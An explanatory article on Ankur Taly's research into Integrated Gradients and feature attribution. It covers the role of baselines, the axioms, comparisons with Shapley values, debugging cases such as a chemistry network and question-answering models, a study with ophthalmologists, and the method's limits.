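# Ankur Taly on what feature attribution can and cannot reveal about models

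## What does a feature attribution measure, and why does the baseline matter?

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single prediction of a machine learning model. An attribution method takes one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, and gives each pixel, word or field a number for how much it contributed to the output. Interest in these methods grew with deep neural networks, which have so many weights that a person reading them would learn almost nothing about why the model labeled a particular photograph "fireboat".

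Ankur Taly is a computer scientist who introduced Integrated Gradients, one of the best-known attribution methods, with Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan at Google. By 2019 he was head of data science at Fiddler, a company that builds explainable AI software, according to O'Reilly's speaker page *Ankur Taly* (2019). He was back at Google according to a later speaker biography from Carahsoft. His papers listed in ML Anthology's *Taly, Ankur* include two from 2025 on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents fetched by a search step.

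Attribution answers a narrower question than people usually have in mind. Someone who asks why a model turned down a loan may want to know what rule the model applied, or what the applicant could do about it. Attribution produces a list of numbers, which doesn't directly answer either question. Taly has called it a "reductive formulation" of the why question, but still a useful one. In *Why did the network make this prediction?*, the slides for a June 2017 talk at the research institute SRI, he remarks that getting the problem statement right is the hard part. He defines the problem as distributing the prediction score over the input features, in proportion to their contributions, "with respect to a certain baseline input", and most of the difficulty comes from that baseline.

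### Gradients and saturation

In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value, and these products add up to the prediction minus the intercept. The gradient seems like the natural extension of the coefficient to a neural network, because it measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes a little, and in a linear model it equals the coefficient. But a network's output tends to flatten out, which is called saturation. Once the evidence for a label is strong, the score is near 1, small changes to the input barely change it, and the gradients are all close to zero.

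The 2017 post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, discusses a photograph that an image classifier labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the results gave 0.000046, so the gradients accounted for almost none of the score. The pixels they highlighted lay under a bridge and had no obvious connection with fireboats. The Google team then darkened the photograph in steps, down to black, and measured the score at each step. The score rose sharply at low brightness and was flat above about a fifth of full brightness. Gradients from the dark copies, where the score was still changing, highlighted the boat and its spout of water.

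In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate the failure with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is 1 higher than at x = 0, but the gradient is zero.

### The formula and its axioms

Integrated Gradients gets around the flat region by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to feature i is

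IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, and the factor in front is the feature's change from x′ to x. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying that by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

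A program approximates the integral with a sum. It computes the gradient at m evenly spaced steps from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients for each feature, and multiplies each average by that feature's change from its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact answer, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

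Developers can check whether they have taken enough steps because the exact attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′). This is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to paths. The method satisfies several other axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Insensitivity: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
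- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their insides work.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable features with equal values in the input, and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions.

The three turned to axioms because they could not find a trustworthy experiment. An attribution map may look wrong because of the model, the method, or the altered images in the test, and none of the empirical tests they considered could separate these causes.

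More than one attribution method satisfies the axioms. Integrated Gradients is a path method, meaning it integrates gradients along a path from baseline to input. Such a path need not be straight; it could change one feature completely before changing another. The 2017 theorem is that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. But methods that average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, and the best known of these gives the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is switched from its baseline value to its input value, taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time.

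Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". Their further argument for the straight line is partly about computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and switching them from baseline to input one at a time takes 10,000 runs of the network for a single order.

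Taly's slides omit the qualification and present Integrated Gradients as the only method that satisfies the whole list. The blog post is closer to the theorem because it includes the proviso "up to certain convex combinations", meaning weighted averages. The axioms hold for every choice of baseline x′, so they can't be used to choose one.

### One prediction, several answers

A small example shows how much room that leaves. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, and explain the output 6 at the input (2, 3).

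With baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5. Multiplied by the distance 2, that gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and the distance is 3, so x₂ gets 3 as well. (A program taking 20 steps would report 3.15 for each, a total of 6.3, and the completeness check would show the 5% error.)

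If the baseline is (2, 0) instead, the first feature does not change, so its distance and attribution are both zero. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 2 along the whole path and the distance is 3, so x₂ gets all 6.

| Baseline | f at the baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −3 | 9 | 6 |

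All four baselines score zero, and all four rows satisfy completeness. In the last row, x₁ gets a negative attribution because moving from 4 down to 2 lowers the product. Each calculation is correct. The second row, for example, is the right answer for someone who treats x₁ = 2 as given and wants to know what raising x₂ did. But a baseline with a neutral score isn't enough to determine how credit is split between x₁ and x₂.

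The example also shows that a feature equal to its baseline value always gets zero attribution, however much the model depends on it. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels never get any attribution, even when the object in the photograph is black.

### Why Taly wants a baseline anyway

Taly holds that explanations need a baseline. The 2017 slides call the baseline "central to any explanation method" and liken it to the counterfactual in causal reasoning, because blaming something means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

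He has illustrated the point with an example from psychology. *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) discusses a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips, a case taken from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. His wife says the parsnips caused it, while his doctor says the ulcer did. Kahneman and Miller think the two are explaining different things. The wife is comparing today with other days, when he had the ulcer and felt fine, and the doctor is comparing him with people who have no ulcer. Whatever a comparison holds fixed can't come out as the cause, which is also why there is a zero in the second row of the table.

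In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave more conservative practical advice than the example suggests. They tell developers to choose a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. They add the second condition because someone can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions against that picture would then reflect the microscope as well. For object recognition they suggest a black image. For text they suggest a vector of zeros in place of the word embeddings (the numerical codes for words). This isn't a valid sentence, but they argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. They say that one can then ignore the baseline and read the attributions as dividing up the output itself. The table shows that this holds for the total but not for the individual shares.

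Some problems, such as LinkedIn's ranking of candidates for recruiters, have no blank input of this kind. A profile full of zeros does not represent the absence of a candidate in the way a black image represents the absence of objects. A profile that is average for one search may also be excellent or very poor for another, so no single input is neutral across all searches. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the same problem with weather and climate models. The atmosphere has no "off" state, and the sensible reference could be the average for that day of the year, another forecast, or another run of the same forecasting system, depending on what the analyst wants explained. The paper still counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes clear which question the analyst is asking. Taly similarly describes the baseline as an "analysis knob" that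 the analyst adjusts deliberately.

### References as part of the question

The fullest version of this idea is *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019), which Taly wrote with Luke Merrick at Fiddler. Shapley values are supposed to be unique given their axioms, but several popular methods that compute them disagree about the same prediction, even when the computation is exact. They disagree because they handle missing features differently. A Shapley calculation requires the model's output when some features are missing, but the model requires a value in every field, so each method fills the gaps with values from a different distribution.

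Their toy case is a system that recommends job applicants to a moving company. It recommends every man and ignores whether the applicant is a good lifter. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the original definition of SHAP, one of the most popular of these methods, splits the credit equally, 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. When sex is left out, this method fills it in from the data on people who lift well, who are all male, so lifting appears to raise the score. Someone auditing the system for sex discrimination would be misled. KernelSHAP, a variant that draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. A third method, IME, which treats all possible values as equally likely, gives 0.50 and 0. Both KernelSHAP and IME show that lifting is irrelevant, but their values for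 being male differ because KernelSHAP compares the man with a group that is 90% male and IME compares him with one that is half male.

Merrick and Taly then prove that when a method draws its missing values from a fixed reference distribution, its attribution is the average of many simpler ones, each computed against a single reference input. Every such attribution is therefore a comparison with some population, whether or not the user knows which. They propose choosing that population deliberately, in a procedure they call "formulate, approximate, explain". The analyst first formulates a contrastive question, such as why an essay got a B+ rather than an A−, and so compares the essay only with those that got an A−. The analyst then samples references from that group and computes attributions against each, with confidence intervals. Finally, the analyst summarises the results in a way that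 shows any variation that an average would hide.

They try this on a model that predicts default on loans from Lending Club, an online lender. The model gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When the baseline is all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each get an attribution of 0.00, and nearly all the attribution goes to the number of recently opened accounts (0.10). When the baseline is only accepted applications, recently opened accounts still get the most (0.11), but credit score and income rise to 0.02 and debt-to-income ratio to 0.03. Those three attributions are small, but someone who saw only the first set would conclude that credit score had nothing to do with the rejection.

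The warning about averages comes from a model of hourly bicycle rentals. In a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day has a mean attribution of only about 3, but it is the largest factor against more than 60% of individual references. The mean is small because large positive and negative attributions cancel. With a sample of 100 references, the 95% confidence interval for that mean ran from −36 to 15.

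This is a change from 2017. Merrick and Taly note that earlier methods look for a neutral, "informationless" reference, and say it is useful to consider arbitrary ones. Their evidence is modest. The models have five features each, and they argue for the contrastive version because its question is more apt, without testing whether loan officers or applicants reason better with it. A free choice of references also allows abuse, since a lender could look for the comparison group that shrinks the attribution of an awkward feature. An attribution therefore seems incomplete without its reference group.

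### Where baselines go wrong

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues made an early criticism in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then lowered every pixel value by 1 and made a second network whose first-layer biases cancel the shift. The two networks have identical weights, predictions and gradients, yet Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives them different attribution maps. Defining the baseline as the darkest pixel value in the dataset removes the difference. But when the researchers then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again adjusting the biases to cancel it, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients map under every baseline they tried.

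What this proves depends on whether one defines a baseline by its numbers or by what they represent. In the shifted data, black is −1 and white is 0, so the all-zero baseline is now a white image instead of a black one. Shifting the baseline along with the data, checkerboard included, leaves the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the gradients unchanged, so the attributions match again. The problem is therefore with any rule, such as "use zeros", that ignores what the numbers represent, not with the formula. This matters in practice because people often rescale data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that zero is the default in many implementations and "often pathological". It also matters more now that researchers use attributions to correct models and steer their output, since *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that weaknesses of this sort can carry over into those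 procedures.

In 2020 Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared the usual baselines for images: black, random noise, a blurred copy of the input, and the image furthest from it in pixel values. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reports their conclusion that none was the best choice. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ shows why. Blurring hardly changes a smooth patch of sky, so the sky gets little credit. Noise will match some pixels by accident. The furthest image avoids matches, but one can infer the original from it, so it hardly represents an absence of information.

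*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored Integrated Gradients with different baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using DiffID, a measure of how well the attributions rank the pixels that matter to the model. The method scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph, so changing the baseline alone nearly doubled the score. The paper's own variant, which takes a different path, stayed between 0.31 and 0.35. However, DiffID works by adding and removing pixels, and the 2017 paper questioned this kind of test because the altered images look like nothing the network has seen.

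Sundararajan and colleagues had speculated that the Shapley calculation might produce artefacts because it runs the network on odd mixtures of input and baseline. The straight line has the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* observes that a line starting from a black image also passes through inputs far from the training data.

One common response is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes among other remedies, does this for Integrated Gradients, with baselines drawn from a reference distribution, typically the data. The arithmetic resembles Merrick and Taly's, but the purpose is nearly opposite, because they want the analyst to choose the comparison and averaging over the whole dataset avoids that choice. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines along the line between a first reference and the input. This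 may make the attributions more stable, but someone still has to pick the first reference.

Another response is to choose a separate baseline for each input. Morasso and colleagues define a neutral baseline as a point on the decision boundary, where a classifier favours no class. The boundary contains many points, just as f = x₁·x₂ is zero everywhere on both axes, so they need a second criterion to choose one for each input. So far they have tested the method only on synthetic data.

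In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out that in some medical scans the disease shows up as a missing signal. When a patient's oesophagus fails to contract, a pressure recording shows low values where they should be high. An all-zero baseline matches those values, which removes the attribution from the area the doctor needs to see. They instead use a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same patient's scan as the baseline. On three medical datasets, this gave more faithful and better localised attributions than black, blurred or noisy baselines, or Expected Gradients.

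That neatness comes partly from how the baseline is constructed. The healthy version differs from the original mainly in the diseased region, and the attribution has to be zero wherever the two agree. If the classifier had learned to rely on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, and the generator left the stamp unchanged, the stamp would get no attribution. Geiger and colleagues do require the classifier's score to be near neutral on the healthy version. A score that stayed high would suggest that something outside the diseased region was driving the prediction, but the attribution map would not show what it was.

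## What has attribution revealed about models in practice?

The hospital stamp is a made-up example, but Taly and his co-authors have found similar faults in real models. Their project page, *Integrated Gradients*, recommends the method to developers for debugging, to analysts for exploring a network's logic, and to end users who want some idea of why a model made a prediction. Taly's own cases involve debugging, finding spurious features, and building trust. Most of the evidence for the first two comes from individual discoveries, but there is an experiment with doctors on trust.

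### A fault in a chemistry network

Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. The input is a list of atoms and a list of atom pairs, with the type of bond or the distance between each pair. For one active molecule, the bonded pairs contributed 46% of the score and the other pairs contributed −3%, which makes chemical sense.

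In another version of the network, several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions although they had different neighbours. Neighbours matter a great deal in chemistry. For example, the oxygen in an alcohol's OH group has the same number and type of bonds as the one in a carboxylic acid's, but only the second makes the molecule a proper acid. The team examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the atom features with the pair features, so any two atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically.

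This is the clearest of Taly's cases, because the network's architecture confirmed the suspicion. The symmetry axiom was also useful here, because it made a string of exact ties a hint that the network could not tell these atoms apart, though unrelated features can also tie by accident. Someone had to know enough chemistry to find the ties strange and enough about the network to trace their cause. Sundararajan and colleagues do not report whether fixing the fault improved the predictions.

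### Radiologists' markings and "charles"

In talks, Taly has shown a chest X-ray model whose attributions fell on markings that radiologists had made on the image. If radiologists tend to mark images where they have seen something, such markings could predict disease quite well in a hospital's archive, but a new patient's scan would not have them yet. A viewer needs little expertise to see that a marking is not part of the patient. Finding out how much the model depends on it takes another step, such as erasing the marking and running the model again.

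The "charles" case comes from a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes/no. Sundararajan and colleagues hoped to extract rules from it for a hand-written system. Most attributions agreed with rules that people already use ("how many" calls for a number), and some suggested new ones, such as "total number". But in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no answer. Presumably the name had appeared in yes/no questions in the training data.

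Any English speaker can see that this is wrong, but the team only reported it as an observation. The attribution shows that "charles" raised the score for this question relative to the baseline. The classifier might still have handled "When was Charles Oakley born?" correctly.

### Did the model understand the question?

A year later, in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) did much more to check what the attributions suggested. They studied three question-answering systems from 2017 and 2018, all long obsolete, so the results are of interest for the method but provide little evidence about current models.

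The first system answered questions about images by choosing among 3,000 common answers, and was right 61.1% of the time. When someone asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had much attribution. When the team changed some of the other words to ask how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking, the system still answered "very".

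To study the whole model rather than one example, they computed attributions for questions across the dataset, using an empty question with the same image as the baseline. They ranked words by how often each received the highest attribution. Then they deleted all but the top-ranked words from the questions and measured accuracy as they let more words back in, up to 5,305. With the single word "color", the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. According to Taly's slides, 100 words were enough for 80%. The next words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The team suspected that the model used such words to work out the type of answer, then picked one of the few answers of that type that it could give for the image.

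The result for "color" is less dramatic than it sounds, because the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no words. It still answered about 27% of questions correctly, and "color" added only a little to that. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the model relied largely on the image. It may instead have fallen back on a popular answer such as "yes", which is often right whatever the image shows. Their test can't separate these explanations because they always left the image in place.

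They also excluded questions from the attribution analysis if the model gave the same answer to the empty question, since attributions are uninformative when the input and the baseline have the same prediction. But these are the questions whose wording made no difference to the answer. They found this by deleting the words, and could not have found it with attribution.

In another test, the team replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently received low attribution, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". On average across ten such nouns, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. A person would have objected that many of the new questions made no sense, but the model had to choose one of its 3,000 answers, so the figure probably overstates how much the model ignored the subject.

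The most convincing test added harmless-looking phrases to the start of each question. The team wrote three phrases from words with high attribution, such as "in not a lot of words", and each cut accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%. The model answered only 19% of questions correctly with every one of the three. Phrases made of words with low attribution, such as "tell me", lowered accuracy far less, and the model answered 46.9% of questions correctly with all three of those. Both sets look equally innocent to a human reader, so the attributions gave the team information about the model that they could not have got from reading the questions.

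The second system, Neural Programmer, answered questions about tables by choosing a short series of operations, much like a database query. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", it chose, among others, an operation that takes the first row of the table, and the attributions linked this choice to the word "gold". The answer was right only because the table happened to list countries in order of medals. To notice this, the reader had to know what each operation did as well as understand English. The team then ran the system on altered tables, where the order of the rows was no longer a reliable guide, and its accuracy dropped from 33.5% to 23%. Adding phrases with misleading trigger words reduced accuracy to 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for control phrases.

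The third system found answers in a paragraph of text. Other researchers had already fooled such systems by adding a sentence that resembled an answer but didn't change the correct one. Mudrakarta and colleagues took 1,000 of these attempts and checked whether the added sentence left out any high-attribution noun or adjective from the question. The attack worked 37% of the time when the sentence left out such a word and 60% of the time when it didn't. Attributions could therefore help predict which attacks would succeed, though far from perfectly.

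The whole approach depends on the team's stated premise that most people are experts at answering questions. They can see at once that "bricks" matters and "the" does not, but few can do the same with a retinal scan.

### Doctors, grades and heat maps

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and Google had trained a network to grade its severity from photographs. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the attributions for one photograph fell on visible lesions, and suggested that specialists might use such attribution maps to build trust in the network. Google's researchers then tested how the maps affected doctors.

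In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 images from 1,612 patients on a five-level scale. The doctors graded unassisted, with a histogram of the model's predicted grades, or with the histogram and a heat map (an attribution map laid over the photograph). The researchers compared the doctors' grades with a reference standard that specialists had agreed on.

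| | Unassisted | Grades only | Grades and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for moderate or worse disease | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the doctors caught, and specificity is the share of the remaining cases that they correctly cleared. Showing the grades raised sensitivity by 8.1 points. Adding the heat map raised it by another 1.2 points, well within the margin of error.

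Google's page for the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (listed there as Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), has a different abstract, which covers nine readers and 1,804 images and reports a somewhat better result for the maps. Among patients with the disease, doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time unassisted, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with both grades and maps. The model alone was right 57.5% of the time. About two thirds of the doctors' improvement still came from the grades. The maps helped most when the image was poor, when the model was unsure about a diseased eye, or when there were signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment.

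Sayres and colleagues found that accuracy for patients without retinopathy fell when doctors saw grades and heat maps (P = 0.006). A plausible reason is that a heat map usually highlights something, and a highlighted patch on a healthy retina can look like a missed lesion. The drop matters because most people screened are healthy.

Both kinds of assistance made doctors more confident and slower, though they sped up with practice, especially with the maps. Confidence should rise when the model is right and fall when it is wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, a Google post about the study (Sayres and Krause, 2018), describes an eye with moderate disease that two out of three unassisted doctors had graded as healthy. The model also leaned towards "healthy", but its histogram showed some probability of moderate disease, and all three doctors who saw the histogram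 graded the eye correctly. Their trust in the model seems well placed here, and it came from seeing the model's uncertainty, without a heat map.

Attribution maps that highlight lesions also don't prove that a network grades the way doctors do. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet investigated whether these networks follow the same criteria as human specialists.

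### Planting the fault first

Umang Bhatt, Alice Xiang and colleagues, including Taly, interviewed about fifty people for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most deployed explanations were for machine learning engineers debugging their own models, not for the people the predictions affected.

A lot depends on whether engineers can find faults this way. Taly's cases can't settle that, because they are successes selected for publication. There is no record of how often people looked at attributions from a faulty model and noticed nothing. To find out, researchers have to plant a fault in a model and see who catches it.

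In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could then tell skies from forests with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Integrated Gradients and most of the other methods placed a lot of the attribution on the backgrounds. But when the researchers instead flipped 10% of the training labels, the attributions for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as when its label was correct. This is not very surprising, since a map that highlights the dog can't show whether "dog" was the right label.

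They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 for both a sound model and one that relied on spurious backgrounds. Simpler gradient maps did better, with medians of 4 for the sound model and 2 for the spurious one. For every method, most participants said that the spurious model's maps had not highlighted what they expected, but many were still unwilling to reject it. Participants firmly rejected the model with flipped labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

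The participants had images that contained the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody knows what to look for. In two sets of X-rays and one of dog images, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to training images of one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

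They then compared attribution maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. The scores for Integrated Gradients were:

| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The left column shows that the method can find a visible tag. The right column is more troubling because, for dog breeds, the map implicated the tag almost as strongly in the model that did not rely on it as in the model that did. Some of this may be due to the measure, since two maps can score well just by being dark in the same places. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. A map can highlight a background without showing whether the model is responding to the blur or to the scenery.

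On images without the tag, the Integrated Gradients maps of the spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. The researchers consider this weak by their rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an engineer usually has no second model for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

This is why a suspected flaw is much easier to find. An engineer who suspects hospital tags can pick out tagged images, compute attributions for the class the tag might predict, and then remove the tag to see if the prediction changes. Without the suspicion, the engineer has to come across a tagged image by luck, notice the tag among everything else that is highlighted, and realise that it has nothing to do with the disease. Taly's chemistry fault and "charles" show that people sometimes notice things they weren't looking for. It helped that the ties were exact and that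 a first name plainly has nothing to do with the type of a question.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The study used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, so its results are only indirect evidence about Integrated Gradients. Participants who had not been warned about spurious signals gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad, against 4 with no explanation. The maps made them somewhat warier, but they still did not reject the model. A warning did not lower the SmoothGrad rating further. Only warned participants who used TCAV, a method that tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names, rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

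*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective after all.

### Integrated Gradients at Uber

In October 2025, Uber described a large deployment in *Enabling Deep Model Explainability with Integrated Gradients at Uber*. Engineers can run the method while training and evaluating models, or in a notebook to investigate a single prediction. One team found that a feature that was irrelevant in training had become dominant in production because the incoming data had changed, so they fixed the data pipeline.

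The team had attributions for the same feature at two stages, so the change stood out without anyone having to recognise something strange in a picture. This kind of comparison also depends less on the choice of baseline, provided the baseline stays the same. It seems a more dependable way to find unsuspected faults than looking through maps one at a time, though it would miss a spurious feature that had been important from the start.

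Uber's engineers also checked the attributions by altering the features that each method ranked highest. The models' performance fell more when they altered the top features from Integrated Gradients than when they altered those from SHAP or LIME, another popular explanation method. This is Uber's account of its own system, and it includes no figures for the comparison or count of faults that the method missed. Uber acknowledges that choosing baselines and which layers of the network to explain still requires deep knowledge of the model.

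## What does an attribution leave out?

Attributions cannot answer some questions, even with a sensible baseline and a user who knows the model well. Taly and his co-authors named most of these early on. Sundararajan and colleagues said at the end of their 2017 paper that they had not addressed interactions between features or the logic a network uses. The post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog added that the method explains one prediction at a time and gives no direct view of the model as a whole. In his SRI talk, Taly also mentioned correlated features and pointed to separate research on explaining a prediction by the training data.

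Each attribution explains only one prediction. Developers can partly get around this limit by collecting attributions over many inputs, as was done in the question-answering study, but it is harder to recover the model's logic, which attributions also leave out.

### Even and odd pixels

In 2019 Taly co-presented a tutorial on explainable AI at KDD, a data-mining conference. It included a case where attributions are useless: a model that looks at a black-and-white image and answers TRUE when the number of black pixels is even. If xᵢ is 1 for a black pixel and 0 for a white one, a formula for such a model is

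F(x) = (1 + ∏ᵢ(1 − 2xᵢ)) / 2

Each black pixel multiplies the product by −1, so F is 1 (TRUE) when the number of black pixels is even and 0 when it is odd. The baseline is an all-white image, which has no black pixels and so scores 1.

Suppose the image has two black pixels. On the straight line from the baseline, both have the value α, and the gradient for each is −(1 − 2α). This rises from −1 to +1 and averages zero, so both pixels get zero attribution. The white pixels also get zero, because they match the baseline. The attribution map is therefore blank, even though flipping any one pixel would change the model's answer.

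With three black pixels, the gradient for each is −(1 − 2α)², which averages to an attribution of −⅓. The three attributions add up to −1, matching the fall from 1 to 0. But three equal scores don't indicate that the model is checking for an even number of black pixels. The Shapley value gives the same results, because it also has to split the total equally among the black pixels. A uniformly grey baseline, which scores ½, doesn't help either, because it gives every pixel in the image the same share.

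The model's rule can be explained in a sentence, but not with a list of pixel scores. Few real models are this extreme, with every pixel's effect depending on all the others, but two interacting features are enough to cause the same problem.

### Different logic, same scores

These three models get identical attributions at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0):

| Model | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Output at (1, 1) | Output if x₂ drops to 0 |
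|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |

The gradient with respect to x₁ averages ½ along the line for all three models. For the product, it equals x₂, which rises from 0 to 1. For the average, it is ½ throughout. For the last model, it is 1 − x₂, which falls from 1 to 0. Someone who saw only the attributions could not tell whether the model needs both features (the product), adds their separate effects (the average), or needs only one of them (the last model).

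Taly gave an example from advertising, in which a search for "Facebook" and an ad for facebook.com together imply a high click rate. He used it to argue against the simpler method of removing one feature at a time. Removing either feature destroys the whole effect, so that method gives full credit to both. Integrated Gradients avoids this double counting, but saying that the search term and the domain each contributed half can suggest two separate effects. An advertiser might wrongly expect to keep half the benefit with a different domain.

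### What the viewer has to know already

In his SRI talk, Taly also described a hypothetical model that predicts a person's age from a photograph of the retina. He asked how anyone would interpret its attributions.

Doctors already know that certain lesions indicate diabetic retinopathy. They can check that the attributions fall on those lesions, then look at whatever else is highlighted, which could be a new sign of disease or a fault in the model. But if the age model's attributions fall on a stretch of blood vessel, a viewer who doesn't know how retinas age can't tell whether the vessel changes with age or whether, say, the clinic photographed its older patients with a different camera. The attributions may be just as accurate as in the first case, but the viewer has nothing to compare them with.

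Taly concluded that attributions help when the causality is "somewhat known" to the human, but otherwise don't offer much insight alone. He tentatively suggested clustering attributions across examples or exploring feature interactions. The need for some prior knowledge is a serious limit for scientists, who most want an explanation when a model has found a pattern nobody understands. Attributions can show them where to look, but they would need other evidence to understand the pattern.

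### Understanding the model or the data

In his slides, Taly distinguishes understanding a model from understanding data, and says that attributions do not deal with correlations. Suppose a lender's records include postcode and ethnicity, which are closely related, and its model uses only postcode. Integrated Gradients gives ethnicity an attribution of zero. This correctly describes the model, but the lender's decisions may still differ sharply between ethnic groups, and finding that out requires examining the data.

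Merrick and Taly count it as a flaw when a method credits a feature that the model ignores, as SHAP did with good lifters at the moving company. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that other researchers welcome such credit because it can expose a proxy for a protected characteristic. Kumar and colleagues call the choice of whether to account for correlations between features a "catch-22". Ignoring the correlations means running the model on unrealistic combinations of features, but accounting for them requires a model of how all the features are related, and the results can change when someone adds a redundant feature.

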